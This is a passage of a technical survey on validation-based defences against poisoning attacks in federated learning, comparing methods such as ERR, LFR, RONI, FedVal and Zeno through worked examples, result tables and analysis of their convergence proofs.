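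A logistic regression needs fewer than 8,000 multiplications to classify an image, so the whole test takes little computing time. For a large neural network, the test could take more computing time than anything else the server does. The time is proportional to the number of clients, the number of validation images and the time needed to run the model once.

The server can take shortcuts in the aggregation. Under the mean, it can compute each model B by subtracting one update from the total, as (100·A − x_i)/99. Under Krum, it can calculate the distances between all pairs of updates once and reuse them. It must still evaluate the models, but it can evaluate many of them in parallel, as Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *FedVal* for validation-based defences in general.

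### Later tests of ERR

Researchers still use ERR as a baseline for new defences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *FedGraM* on harder tasks and against newer attacks. They call it RONI, but the test they describe compares aggregated models with and without each update, and they cite Fang and colleagues for it. In their main experiments, 50 of the 500 clients were malicious, and the server drew 50 clients at random each round. The clients trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals in ten classes) or SVHN (digits from photographed house numbers).

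The attacks included the trimmed-mean attack of Fang and colleagues and label flipping. In LIE ("a little is enough"), malicious clients shift each parameter away from the honest average by little enough to pass as normal variation. In MinMax and MinSum, they shift the honest average backwards as far as possible while keeping the result within a distance limit from the honest updates. In MPAF, fake clients all pull the global model towards the same bad model.

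The table shows test accuracy in per cent for moderately non-IID data, so higher is better.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain mean | CIFAR-10, ERR | SVHN, plain mean | SVHN, ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 71.3 | 72.7 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| LIE | 66.7 | 67.9 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Trimmed-mean attack | 38.7 | 74.3 | 19.7 | 21.8 |
| MinMax | 48.6 | 63.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 |
| MinSum | 18.0 | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.6 |
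| MPAF | 28.5 | 33.0 | 20.6 | 21.9 |

ERR did very well in two cases, the trimmed-mean attack on CIFAR-10 and MinMax on SVHN. Label flipping and LIE did little damage on SVHN even under the plain mean, so ERR had little to correct there. Against MinSum and MPAF it was nearly useless on both datasets. The figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because Wu and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. Their description of ERR does not specify how many updates it discarded or how many validation examples it used, so it is hard to say how much a different setting would have changed the results.

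The trimmed-mean attack gave opposite results on the two datasets. Accuracies close to 19.6% recur throughout the SVHN results, and this is probably the accuracy of a model that gives every image the most common label. If the model did this from the start and no single update could change it, leaving out any one client would not have changed the predicted labels. Every update would then have had zero impact on the error rate, so ERR would have discarded updates with no basis for choosing among them while the attack continued. This is a guess, but it fits Wu and colleagues' point that accuracy on a small set is a poor guide to the quality of updates early in training. In the fifth round of a MinSum attack, they found that accuracy on 100 images separated individual models poorly.

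The number of attackers also made a large difference. Against MinSum on CIFAR-10, ERR reached 69% when 5% of the clients were malicious, compared with 31% for the plain mean. ERR fell to 25% with 10% malicious clients and to 20% with 15%.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a smaller federation of 50 clients, all of which took part in every round. Here ERR sometimes did much worse than using no defence, as it had in 2020. Under the MinMax attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.5% with ERR and 65.6% with the plain mean. Under the trimmed-mean attack on SVHN, it was 19.8% with ERR and 87.4% without it.

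Their own defence, FedGraM, still tests updates on trusted examples but replaces the error rate with a finer measure. The server runs each client's model on one image per class and compares the internal representations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes before it chooses a label. A good model represents different classes differently, so FedGraM discards the 30% of models whose representations are most alike across classes. In the experiments with 500 clients, it reached 71.3% on CIFAR-10 and 93.3% on SVHN against MinSum.

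Wu and colleagues then designed an attack specifically against FedGraM, in which malicious clients train their models to give every image a different representation, even images of the same class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 22% and 41%, depending on how the data was distributed. It recovered to between 66% and 72% when the server applied the trimmed mean to the models that FedGraM had accepted. These experiments did not include an attack designed specifically against ERR, so even its good results may not hold against one.

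### Later tests of loss

Valadi and colleagues used a simpler form of LFR as a baseline. They describe it as ranking clients by their models' loss on the server's validation set, without comparing aggregates. This version avoids the masking that weakened LFR under Krum and needs only one evaluation per client. In one of their settings, the server drew ten of 40 clients each round, and LFR discarded four of the ten. They chose such a high share partly because a random draw can contain more malicious clients than average.

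On CIFAR-10 with IID data and no attack, discarding 40% of the updates lowered accuracy very slightly. This agrees with the MNIST results from 2020, and the honest clients were again similar enough to replace one another. Valadi and colleagues rate LFR among the stronger defences against poisoning, but they object to discarding a fixed number of updates, because a server that always discards the worst 40% may permanently exclude clients with rare but useful data.

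*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) also uses loss to tell clients apart, but sorts them into clusters. In its experiments, five of the ten clients were malicious, too many for Krum's guarantee to apply. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates. Accuracy was 65.5% with loss-based clustering, 1.9% with the plain mean and 1.7% with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, clustering was only slightly less accurate than the plain mean, at 67.0% against 67.3%.

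These results are much better than ERR's against MinSum with only 10% malicious clients, but the attacks were cruder. Reversed signs, flipped labels and random noise all produce plainly bad updates, and none of these attacks involves searching for updates that can pass as honest.

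## Honest clients with unusual data: the handwritten-digit test and scoring by class

In the 2020 experiment, the server could discard 20 honest updates in every round without measurable harm, because other clients held similar images. Discarding an update does more harm when its client is the only source of a certain kind of data. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) tested RONI under this condition in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. They write that nobody had applied RONI to federated learning before.

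The RONI test is in an appendix to the paper, which mainly proposes FoolsGold, a defence against sybils (fake clients that one attacker controls). FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates keep pointing in the same direction as each other's, and it needs no validation set. It relies on honest clients being different from one another, so the extreme split of data in the RONI test suits it well.

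### Ten clients with one digit each

Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of a single digit. In every round, each client computed one gradient for a classifier with one layer of weights, using 50 of its images chosen at random. The attackers' clients held only images of 1s relabelled as 7s.

With no defence, a single attacker reduced the share of 1s that the model classified correctly from 96.5% to 60.7%. Two attackers reduced it to zero, because they outnumbered the one honest client that had real 1s. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

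For the RONI test, Fung and colleagues used five attackers and a validation set of 10,000 images, with all digits equally represented. Over 3,000 rounds, they scored each client's update by how much it changed the model's performance on this set when applied alone, and a score below zero meant rejection.

All five attackers scored below zero in every round, but so did nine of the ten honest clients. Only the honest client holding the 1s had a positive score. A server that acted on these scores would have stopped the attack but lost almost all of its training data.

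A more lenient cutoff, calibrated on honest clients as Barreno and colleagues calibrated theirs on ordinary emails, could have accepted all ten honest clients, but it would probably have accepted the attackers too. Fung and colleagues found that the total scores did not separate the attackers from most of the honest clients.

### Why the honest updates scored badly

Fung and colleagues give two explanations. An honest client's gradient comes from a small random sample, so it can move the model in the wrong direction in any one round. A client whose data contains only one digit also does badly on a validation set that contains all ten.

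Random error would make a client's score negative in some rounds and positive in others. But nine honest clients had negative scores in every round, so the second explanation must account for most of the result.

The arithmetic of the classifier shows how the damage comes about. For an image x with the correct label y, one step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

weights of class y: add η·(1 − p_y)·x

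weights of every other class k: subtract η·p_k·x

Here η is the step size and p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. If pixel values run from 0 for blank paper to 1 for ink, x has no negative entries. A client that holds only 3s therefore raises the model's score for "3" and lowers the scores for the other nine classes on every image that shares some ink with its own, whatever digit the image shows. Some 5s and 8s that the model had classified correctly by a small margin will now come out as 3s.

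When the server averages all ten honest updates, these effects largely balance. For each class, the update from the client that holds it pushes upwards, and the other nine push downwards by smaller amounts. Testing the updates one at a time measures the harm that nearly all of them do individually but misses their combined benefit.

The five attackers had trained the model to label 1s as 7s. The client with the 1s probably received a positive score because its update corrected many of these errors, and this gain outweighed the damage the update did elsewhere. If so, its score depended on the state of the model as well as on the quality of its data.

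### Gains and losses by class

Suppose an honest update raises accuracy on the client's own class by 5 percentage points and lowers it on each of the other nine classes by 2 points. On a balanced validation set, the change in overall accuracy is

(5 − 9·2) / 10 = −1.3 points

RONI with a cutoff of zero rejects the update. The update would have to raise accuracy on its own class by more than 18 points to be accepted. The ten per-class changes in accuracy show that the model can learn something about one class from this client, which can't be seen from their average.

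The average can also hide an attack. On a balanced set of ten classes, an attacker who ruins accuracy on one class and leaves the rest intact can lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points over all of training, and one update in one round has a far smaller effect. Fung and colleagues note that accuracy falls only slightly on the nine digits not under attack, and warn that RONI could miss the attack, depending on the cutoff.

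The two cases are easier to tell apart when each class is scored separately. The honest update improves results on one digit and slightly worsens them on the other nine, while the attacker's update makes them much worse on 1s and perhaps slightly better on 7s. FLShield, a later defence in which clients do the testing, also measures impact by class. The server still needs a rule for weighing an improvement on one class against worse results on the others.

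### The same kind of test with evenly divided data

Fung and colleagues' results seem to contradict simulations by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, in which a check on model accuracy still worked when 40% of the clients were malicious. Both groups used MNIST and nearly the same attack.

The main difference is how they divided the data. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues distributed the images evenly among the clients, following an earlier experiment that assumed IID data. Each of the 1,000 clients would have had about 60 images, with all digits mixed. An honest update from such a client tends to improve the model on every digit, so it passes the test. If the server rejects one by mistake, it barely affects the model, because hundreds of other clients have similar images.

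This probably explains most of the disagreement, but the experiments also differed in other ways. In the experiments by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, clients trained on all their images twice before sending an update, so their updates were less noisy than a gradient from 50 images. The attackers doubled the size of their updates, which made the damage easier to measure. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues reported the final model's accuracy and the attack's success, but not how many honest updates the server rejected, so with IID data a high rate of false rejection could have gone unnoticed.

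### FedVal: weights based on loss by class

FedVal, the defence of Valadi and colleagues, scores each client's model separately on every class and uses the scores as weights in the average. A client with a mediocre score still contributes, but less. The score of client d is

S(d) = sum over all classes k of [ b_k · s₁ · (M_k − L_k,d) / D_k + C·s₁ ]

L_k,d is the loss of the client's model on the validation examples of class k, and M_k is the average of this loss over all clients in the round. The difference M_k − L_k,d is positive if the client does better than average on the class. Dividing by D_k, the mean absolute deviation, expresses the difference relative to how much the losses vary. The paper's definition of D_k is slightly inconsistent, but its description of the effect of D_k suggests that D_k measures the variation between clients.

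The factor b_k gives extra importance to classes that the models have learned badly:

b_k = the larger of 1 and (M_k / M)^s₂

M is the average loss over all classes. If s₂ is 3 and a class has twice the average loss, then b_k is 8, so doing well on that class counts eight times as much as doing well on a class with average loss. The server adjusts s₂ in every round. It tries the current value and four others (0.5 and 5 above and below it), builds a global model with each, and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss.

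Valadi and colleagues set both s₁ and C to 3. They also add a similar term for the overall loss, with s₁ = 5 and no factor b. With ten classes, a client that is exactly average in every respect therefore scores 10·9 + 15 = 105.

Take a round with ten clients, one of which holds only images of a class that the others lack. Its model has a loss of 0.2 on that class, compared with 2.2 for each of the others. On every other class its loss is 1.7, compared with 0.8. Its overall loss is 1.55 and everyone else's is 0.94, so LFR, in the simple form that ranks models by loss, would discard this client first. FedVal, with s₂ = 3, gives these scores:

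| | Rare class | Nine other classes | Overall loss | Baseline | Score | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client with the rare class | +120 | −135 | −25 | 105 | 65 | 6.2% |
| Each of the other nine | −13.3 | +15 | +2.8 | 105 | 109.4 | 10.4% |

The client keeps a little over half the weight of the others, but only because of the factor b. Without b, the rare class would add 15 points instead of 120, and the client's score would be −40. The server also tries other values of s₂, which would give the client 0%, 3%, 11% or 100% of the weight, and it chooses among the values by testing the resulting models.

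FedVal also differs from RONI by comparing each client with the average client. RONI compares the model with and without an update, so it can reject nearly every client. Under FedVal, if ten honest clients each hold one digit and all digits are equally hard, they get equal scores, however much harm each update would do alone.

### Rejection inside a weighting scheme

Valadi and colleagues' algorithm replaces negative scores with zero, so it rejects some updates, although they write that score-based methods never discard good parameters. If every b is 1, a client scores zero when its loss is three mean absolute deviations above average on every class and overall. The constant C therefore sets a cutoff that also depends on the other clients in the round.

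This dependence matters when there are many attackers. Suppose a share f of the clients send equally bad models and the rest send equally good ones. The bad models' loss is 1/(2f) deviations above average. With one attacker among ten clients, that is 5 deviations, and the server gives the attacker no weight. With eight attackers among ten, it is only 0.625, because the bad models largely determine both the average and the deviation. The eight attackers together keep 63% of the weight.

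FedVal nevertheless worked in an experiment with 80% malicious clients, probably because of its search for s₂. A high s₂ multiplies the differences on the worst-learned classes until bad models get negative scores, and the server will choose such a value if the resulting global model has a lower validation loss. Valadi and colleagues present s₂ as a way to balance the classes, but it may also protect the model from a large coalition of malicious clients.

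### FedVal's experiments

Besides CIFAR-10, Valadi and colleagues used FEMNIST and ACSIncome. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten digits and letters. Each of its 3,597 writers was a client, and the server selected 30 of them per round. ACSIncome contains census data for predicting people's incomes.

When 10% of the clients made an untargeted attack on FEMNIST, both FedVal and LFR removed every malicious update that would have had a noticeable effect. LFR always discarded 40% of the updates, or 12 out of 30, of which about nine would have been honest. FedVal reached a higher accuracy than LFR both with and without the attack. On CIFAR-10, where the clients' data was moderately non-IID, FedVal was only slightly better than LFR, and the two were equal when the server also limited the size of updates and added noise for privacy.

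Both methods almost completely blocked an attack in which up to 20% of the clients relabelled horses as deer. When 40% of the clients sent crafted updates, training failed under LFR, but FedVal still produced a working model.

In another experiment, Valadi and colleagues made two of CIFAR-10's ten classes rare by removing them from 70% of the clients. Accuracy on those two classes stayed close to zero under the plain mean and most other methods. FedVal learned both classes, and LFR learned them to some extent.

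LFR helped in this experiment, although Fung and colleagues had found that a similar test rejected clients with rare data. Here, the clients with the rare classes had images of all ten classes. The common clients lacked some classes, so their models had higher loss on a balanced validation set. Testing updates favours clients with broad data, and it protects a rare class only if the clients that hold it also have data from the other classes. Valadi and colleagues did not test clients with a single class.

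FedVal also improved results for less common groups. On FEMNIST, accuracy on lowercase letters rose from 32% with the plain mean to 53%, while accuracy on the more common characters stayed similar. On ACSIncome, the model found 50% of the actual positive cases in an underrepresented group, up from 19%. That result came from a version of the formula that included each group's score, with s₂ set to 30.

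Some of FedVal's advantage over LFR on FEMNIST may come from its validation examples rather than its formula. Valadi and colleagues gave LFR a validation set with the same uneven mix of characters as the training data, but gave FedVal a balanced one. The test set was also balanced.

### What the validation set has to contain

FedVal can work with very few examples. One image per class was enough against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, but the server needed 75 images in total against an attack that relabelled horses as deer. Valadi and colleagues recommend ten per class, which would mean 620 images for the 62 classes in FEMNIST (the digits and the upper- and lower-case letters).

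Getting the right validation examples is harder than getting enough of them. The server has to know every class in advance and hold correctly labelled examples of each. If it has no examples of a rare disease, an update from a hospital that specialises in that disease gets no credit for it and is still penalised for errors on the other classes. To protect a demographic group, the server needs examples labelled by group. Scoring by class also doesn't protect clients with unusual data within a class, such as a rare style of writing 4s, unless the validation set includes that style.

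Colluding attackers could exploit the comparison with the average. Suppose eight honest models have a loss of 0.5 on every class, and an attacker's model has 1.5. With only these nine clients, the attacker is 4.5 deviations above average and gets no weight. If an accomplice adds a model with a loss of 16, the average rises to 2.15, which puts the first attacker's loss below average. The server then excludes only the accomplice and gives the first attacker about 90% of an honest client's weight.

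Valadi and colleagues accept that such attacks are possible in theory, but consider them mostly irrelevant to classification because the loss has a natural limit. However, cross-entropy has no upper limit in principle, since −ln p grows without bound as p approaches zero. A model can reach a loss of 16 just by giving the correct labels a probability of about one in nine million. The server could prevent this by capping the loss, as they suggest for regression.

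### Weighting by accuracy

An earlier defence uses overall accuracy for the same purpose. Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, rank the clients' models by accuracy on the server's validation set and measure how far each falls short of the best. The models closest to the best get double weight. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, summarise the method as giving lower weights to models with low accuracy. It also rejects models completely if their shortfall exceeds a cutoff:

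cutoff = (ln 4 + 1.5·ln 3) × average shortfall ≈ 3.03 × average shortfall

The cutoff comes from a standard rule for outliers, applied on the assumption that the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution.

Each client held only some of the classes, so the data was non-IID. When ten of the 50 clients had randomly changed their labels, the final model classified 96.4% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 40.1% under the plain mean. On CIFAR-10 it reached 85.6%, more than the 82.3% the plain mean reached without an attack. The researchers conclude that rejecting honest clients with poor models improved the result.

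With ten malicious clients out of 30, accuracy on the digits fell to 42.4% because the formula set the cutoff too high. Suppose the honest models are all equally good and the attackers' models all fall short by the same amount g. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, the average shortfall is 0.2·g and the cutoff is 0.61·g, so the server rejects the attackers' models. If a third are malicious, the cutoff is 1.01·g, just above the attackers' shortfall, and the server rejects nobody. A second version, which rejects any model whose shortfall exceeds a quarter of the largest one, reached 96.5% accuracy.

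Three of the four researchers later argued in *RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) that defences based on performance, including their own earlier one, cannot tell clients with skewed data from attackers. They consider rejecting such clients unfair to them and harmful to the model, which may do worse on new kinds of data. The 2020 results could not have shown that harm, because the validation and test images came from the same source.

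The new method still uses examples held by the server, but it compares the reasons for each model's predictions. For each example, the server estimates how much each part of the input influenced the model's output, and it ranks clients highly if their patterns of influence resemble those of other clients. This avoids rejecting a model just because it is inaccurate, but it again relies on Krum's assumption that honest clients resemble one another.

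### Work from 2025 and 2026

The recent paper *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* chooses clients by loss without a fixed cutoff. Its method divides the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and discards the high-loss group. The stated reason is that honest clients, trained on "IID or similar data", tend to have a lower loss on the server's examples. Clients that each hold a single class do not have similar data. The method also forms two groups even when no one is attacking, so if honest clients have very different data, it will discard those with the highest loss.

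The same researchers then designed *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) for non-IID data. The server sorts the models by their loss on its own examples and starts with the best one. It averages that model with the second best and keeps the average if its loss is lower. It continues down the list and stops the first time adding a model does not lower the loss. The server therefore tests combinations of updates, and it does not need to know the number of attackers.

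The early stop can still exclude useful clients. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and three honest clients send 0.7, 0.6 and 1.5. The best single model is 0.7, with a loss of 0.09. Averaging it with 0.6 gives 0.65 and a loss of 0.12, so the server stops and uses 0.7 alone. The average of all three is 0.93, with a loss of 0.004. The text accompanying the algorithm describes a slightly different procedure, in which the server compares the averages of the best one, two, three and so on up to all the models. That procedure would have chosen the average of all three.

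Kritharakis and colleagues report good results with strongly non-IID data and up to 80% malicious clients. The attacks were label flipping and random noise, and the attackers did not coordinate. The method guarantees that the new model's loss on the server's examples is no higher than that of the best honest client's model. This guarantee is weak if every honest client has examples of only one class, since even the best of their models may be poor.

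Non-IID data causes problems for other kinds of defence too. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, reports results for seven data-poisoning attacks on MNIST under two training methods. Averaged over the defences, accuracy was lower with non-IID data in 13 of the 14 cases, while the attacks' success rates rose in seven cases and fell in seven. Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to the attacks, because non-IID data also makes ordinary training harder.

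Outside security research, a high loss can be a reason to include a client. *FedLECC* (2026) describes a way to choose clients for training when none are malicious. The server groups clients with similar mixes of classes and gives priority to groups with a high average loss when picking clients. The loss is measured on the clients' own data, so a high value suggests that the model can still learn from them. But a client with flipped labels would also report a high loss, because a good model's predictions would not match its labels. The server would therefore tend to pick the attacker along with the clients whose data is most needed.

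## Zeno: ranking updates by how much they lower the loss

*Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) bases its aggregation rule on the before-and-after test, in which the server applies one update to the current model and measures how far the loss falls. It also offers a proof that training converges even when most clients are Byzantine. The proof has a gap, but several later defences use the same measurement.

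### The score

In Zeno, each update u is a gradient. If x is the current model and γ is the learning rate, the score of u is

score(u) = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

f_r is the average loss on a few validation examples. The model x − γu is the one the server would get by applying only this update, so the first two terms give the fall in loss. The last term is a penalty for size: ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of the update's entries, and ρ is a small constant. Xie and colleagues include the penalty because a small faulty update does less harm, and honest updates can cancel it more easily.

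Take a model with a single parameter x = 0 and the loss (x − 1)². The true gradient is −2. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the values from the experiments, three possible updates score as follows:

| Update | New parameter | New loss | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (honest) | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.358 |
| +2 (sign reversed) | −0.2 | 1.44 | −0.44 | 0.002 | −0.442 |
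| −20 (ten times too large) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.2 | −0.200 |

The server ranks the updates of all m clients by score, discards the b lowest and averages the other m − b. Here b has the same role as c in LFR. Unlike in LFR, an update's score does not depend on what other clients send, so colluding clients cannot mask one another as they did when Fang and colleagues combined LFR with Krum.

The server draws new validation examples in every round, after the updates arrive. An attacker may know what kind of data the server uses but cannot fit an update to the particular examples.

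### Why the proof needs no honest majority

Suppose three of five clients are Byzantine and b = 3. The honest updates score 0.36 and 0.30, and the Byzantine ones score 0.32, −0.44 and −0.50. The server keeps the honest update that scored 0.36 and the Byzantine update that scored 0.32. This Byzantine update does no harm on the validation examples, because it could be kept only by scoring higher than an honest update.

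This holds in general. Let q be the number of Byzantine clients. The best update overall scores at least as high as the best honest one, the second best at least as high as the second-best honest one, and so on. If b is at least q, the server keeps no more updates than there are honest clients, so every accepted update has an honest counterpart that scored no higher. Krum and the median can only compare updates with one another, so they fail once attackers are in the majority. Zeno uses the validation examples as an independent reference, and the argument needs only one honest client.

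However, the server applies the average of the accepted updates, and two updates that each lower the loss can raise it when averaged. This cannot happen if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but the loss of a neural network is not convex. The penalty ρ‖u‖² compensates for this in the proof if ρ is large enough for the strongest downward curvature of the loss. Xie and colleagues recommend a small ρ in practice, because a large one makes the score less sensitive to the loss. With their values of ρ and γ, the proof covers only losses whose curvature never falls below −0.1, and the curvature of their neural network's loss probably falls below that in places.

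### The convergence theorem

The theorem has these assumptions:

- Honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Their gradients are correct on average, with a variance of at most V and a mean squared length of at most G.
- The validation examples come from the same distribution, so f_r equals the true loss F on average.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient does not change abruptly, and the learning rate is small enough for that degree of smoothness.
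- At least one client is honest, and b is at least q.

Training has converged when the gradient of the true loss is close to zero. After T rounds, according to the theorem,

average of ‖∇F‖² over the rounds ≤ C/√T + 2V · (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)²

C is a constant that depends on the starting point and the loss. The first term shrinks as training goes on, at the same rate as in training without attackers. The second does not shrink. With 20 clients, eight of them Byzantine, its last factor has these values:

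| b | (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)² |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 6.75 |
| 19 | 144 |

At b = 8 the factor is 1/12, which reflects the benefit of averaging 12 honest gradients. With a Byzantine majority of q = 12 and b = 12, the factor rises only to 0.125. The bound worsens quickly when the server discards many more updates than there are attackers, because the server then averages few gradients, which it did not choose at random.

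Rejecting too many updates does some harm, but the larger values in the table exaggerate it. The steep rise comes partly from the method of proof. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, and applying this fact at b = 16 gives 1.5 instead of 6.75.

### A gap in the proof

In *Bant*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues point out that the proof treats the new model's validation loss as an unbiased estimate of its true loss. But Zeno uses the validation examples to select the updates, so the new model's loss on them will tend to be lower than its true loss. The estimate would be unbiased for a model chosen independently of those examples.

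This can matter. Suppose eleven clients train a model to recognise digits, ten of them are Byzantine, and b = 10, so the server keeps only the best update. The honest update lowers the loss by 0.2 on every image. Each Byzantine client favours a different digit. Its update lowers the loss by 1 on images of that digit but raises it by 0.5 on all others, so on average it raises the loss by 0.35.

If the server draws a single validation image, the Byzantine client that favours the digit shown is always selected, with a score of about 1. If it draws four images, a Byzantine update is selected whenever two or more show the same digit, which happens in about half of the rounds. The true loss then rises by 0.07 per round on average. With 100 images, nearly half would have to show the same digit for a Byzantine update to be selected, so the server would almost always select the honest client.

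The correction invalidates the conclusion Xie and colleagues drew from the theorem, that the number of validation examples does not affect the rate of convergence and that one example is enough in theory. The ranking argument is sound, but it guarantees progress only on the sampled examples, so the server needs enough of them to represent the true loss.

### Clients with different data

Xie and colleagues also give a bound for non-IID clients, assuming that the server can still draw validation examples from the entire training set. This is realistic in their example of volunteer computing, where a coordinator owns the data and hands out parts of it, but a server in federated learning usually has no such access.

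The part of this bound that does not shrink with training is

4V/m + 4bG/m + 2b²(m − q)G / (m²(m − b))

With m = 20, q = 8 and b = 9, the bound comes to 0.2·V + 2.2·G. The theorem's assumptions already limit the squared gradient to at most G, so a bound of more than 2G adds no information. The bound is useful only if b is less than a quarter of the number of clients. The guarantee for non-IID data therefore does not cover a Byzantine majority, or even a minority of 25%.

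### Zeno on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. In each round, each client computed a gradient from 100 images, and the server scored the gradients using four images. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and reported the results as learning curves.

Without faulty clients, Zeno with b = 4 learned as fast as the plain mean, and Krum was slightly slower. In one test, faulty clients replaced every label k (from 0 to 9) with 9 − k. Zeno and Krum did about equally well when there were eight faulty clients, but when there were 12, Zeno did much better than Krum, the median and the mean.

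In a second test, the faulty clients all sent the same gradient with its sign reversed. The plain mean worked surprisingly well with eight faulty clients. If gradients are about equally long, 12 honest ones outweigh eight reversed ones, so the average still points the right way, at a fifth of its normal length. With 12 faulty clients, the average points the wrong way, and Zeno was the only rule under which training did not diverge, although training was slower than without faults.

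When the clients held different data and some flipped their labels, Zeno still made reasonable progress, while Krum did much worse. Zeno's results were better than one would expect from the theory for non-IID data.

Four images were enough here, while ERR often failed with 100 images in the experiments of Fang and colleagues. One reason is that Zeno tests each update at full strength, while ERR measures the effect of an update that makes up only a hundredth of an average. Zeno also draws new images in every round, so a client that is misjudged in one round is likely to get a fair score in the next. The faults were also easy to detect, since a reversed gradient raises the loss on almost any image. Unlike those in the digit example, none of the faulty clients tried to exploit the small sample.

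The test takes little computation. With 20 clients, the server evaluates 21 models on four images each, or 84 evaluations, which is less work than one client does in a round. Xie and colleagues roughly estimate that Krum's comparison of all pairs of updates takes 190 operations of similar size.

### Zeno++: one update at a time

Zeno has to wait for all the updates before it can rank them. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any client sends an update, so that slow clients do not hold up the rest. The server therefore has no other updates from the same round to rank each one against. It cannot reliably compare an update with the last few it received either, because one attacker may have sent them all.

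Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. They also avoid evaluating a new model for every update. The server computes a gradient v on its own validation examples and uses it to estimate what an update would do to the loss:

1. When an update arrives, the server rescales it to the same length as v. Call the result g.
2. It accepts the update if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε, where ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product and ε is a small tolerance.
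3. If it accepts the update, it moves the model by −γg.
4. After every k accepted updates, or when it is idle, it recomputes v for the current model.

The inner product is large when both gradients point in similar directions. Since g and v have the same length, the condition in step 2 depends only on the angle θ between them:

cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

In the experiments, ρ was 0.002, and γ and ε were both 0.1. If ‖v‖² is 1, the server accepts any update within about 95 degrees of its own gradient. If ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, it accepts every update, including an exact reversal of that gradient. Rescaling limits the damage by making g as short as v, and no accepted update raises the estimated loss by more than γε, or 0.01.

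The convergence theorem for Zeno++ sets no limit on the number of Byzantine clients or on how outdated their updates are. It requires the validation gradient to stay close to the gradient on the clients' data, and the server to recompute the validation gradient at least every k updates. The theorem counts only accepted updates, so it does not show how long the server has to wait for a useful one, which could be a long time if nearly all clients are malicious.

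Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. They set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation, and the server computed v from 128 of the validation images after every ten accepted updates. Byzantine clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten. With four Byzantine clients, the model learned only slightly more slowly than without an attack. With eight, it learned more slowly still but made reasonable progress, while undefended training failed.

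Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates. Kardam, the only earlier defence for asynchronous training, rejected nearly 99% of them, because it assumes that attackers cannot send long runs of consecutive updates. Noise probably explains the high rate for Zeno++. A gradient from 128 images can be nearly at right angles to one from different images, and about half of such updates will fail a test with a threshold close to 90 degrees.

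A server with 2,500 clean images could also train on them alone and ignore the clients. Xie and colleagues tried this, and the resulting model was much worse than the one trained with Zeno++. At least for this task, a server with enough clean data to judge the clients' updates still needed those updates to train a good model.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

The server must guess how many clients are malicious to set Zeno's b, LFR's c and the corresponding parameters of Krum and the trimmed mean. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analyzed the harm a wrong guess does in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. Their theory covers rules that compare updates with one another and assumes an honest majority.

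Let n be the number of clients, f the true number of Byzantine clients and f̂ the server's guess. Chen and colleagues measure the quality of a rule by a coefficient κ:

(distance from the rule's result to the honest average)² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

Guessing too few attackers can ruin training. If the trimmed mean drops the single largest value of each parameter and two attackers send enormous values, one of those values stays in the average. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge, whatever the learning rate.

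With a high guess, no rule of this kind can have κ smaller than f̂/(n − f − f̂), because it cannot distinguish an unusual honest minority from attackers. Suppose f̂ honest clients send −1 and all other clients, including the attackers, send 0. A rule that can withstand f̂ attackers has to return 0, since the clients that sent −1 might all be malicious. The honest average is −p, where p = f̂/(n − f) is the share of honest clients that sent −1. The squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so κ is at least p/(1 − p), which equals f̂/(n − f − f̂). Chen and colleagues also construct a rule that comes within a factor of 84 of this limit.

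With 16 clients, four of them Byzantine, the limit is 0.5 for the correct guess and 1.4 for a guess of seven. The actual error also depends on the variance of the honest updates, so a high guess adds little error when clients have similar data.

Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean and 16 clients. The Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

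| Guess f̂ | No attackers, very skewed data | No attackers, nearly IID data | Four attackers, very skewed data | Four attackers, nearly IID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
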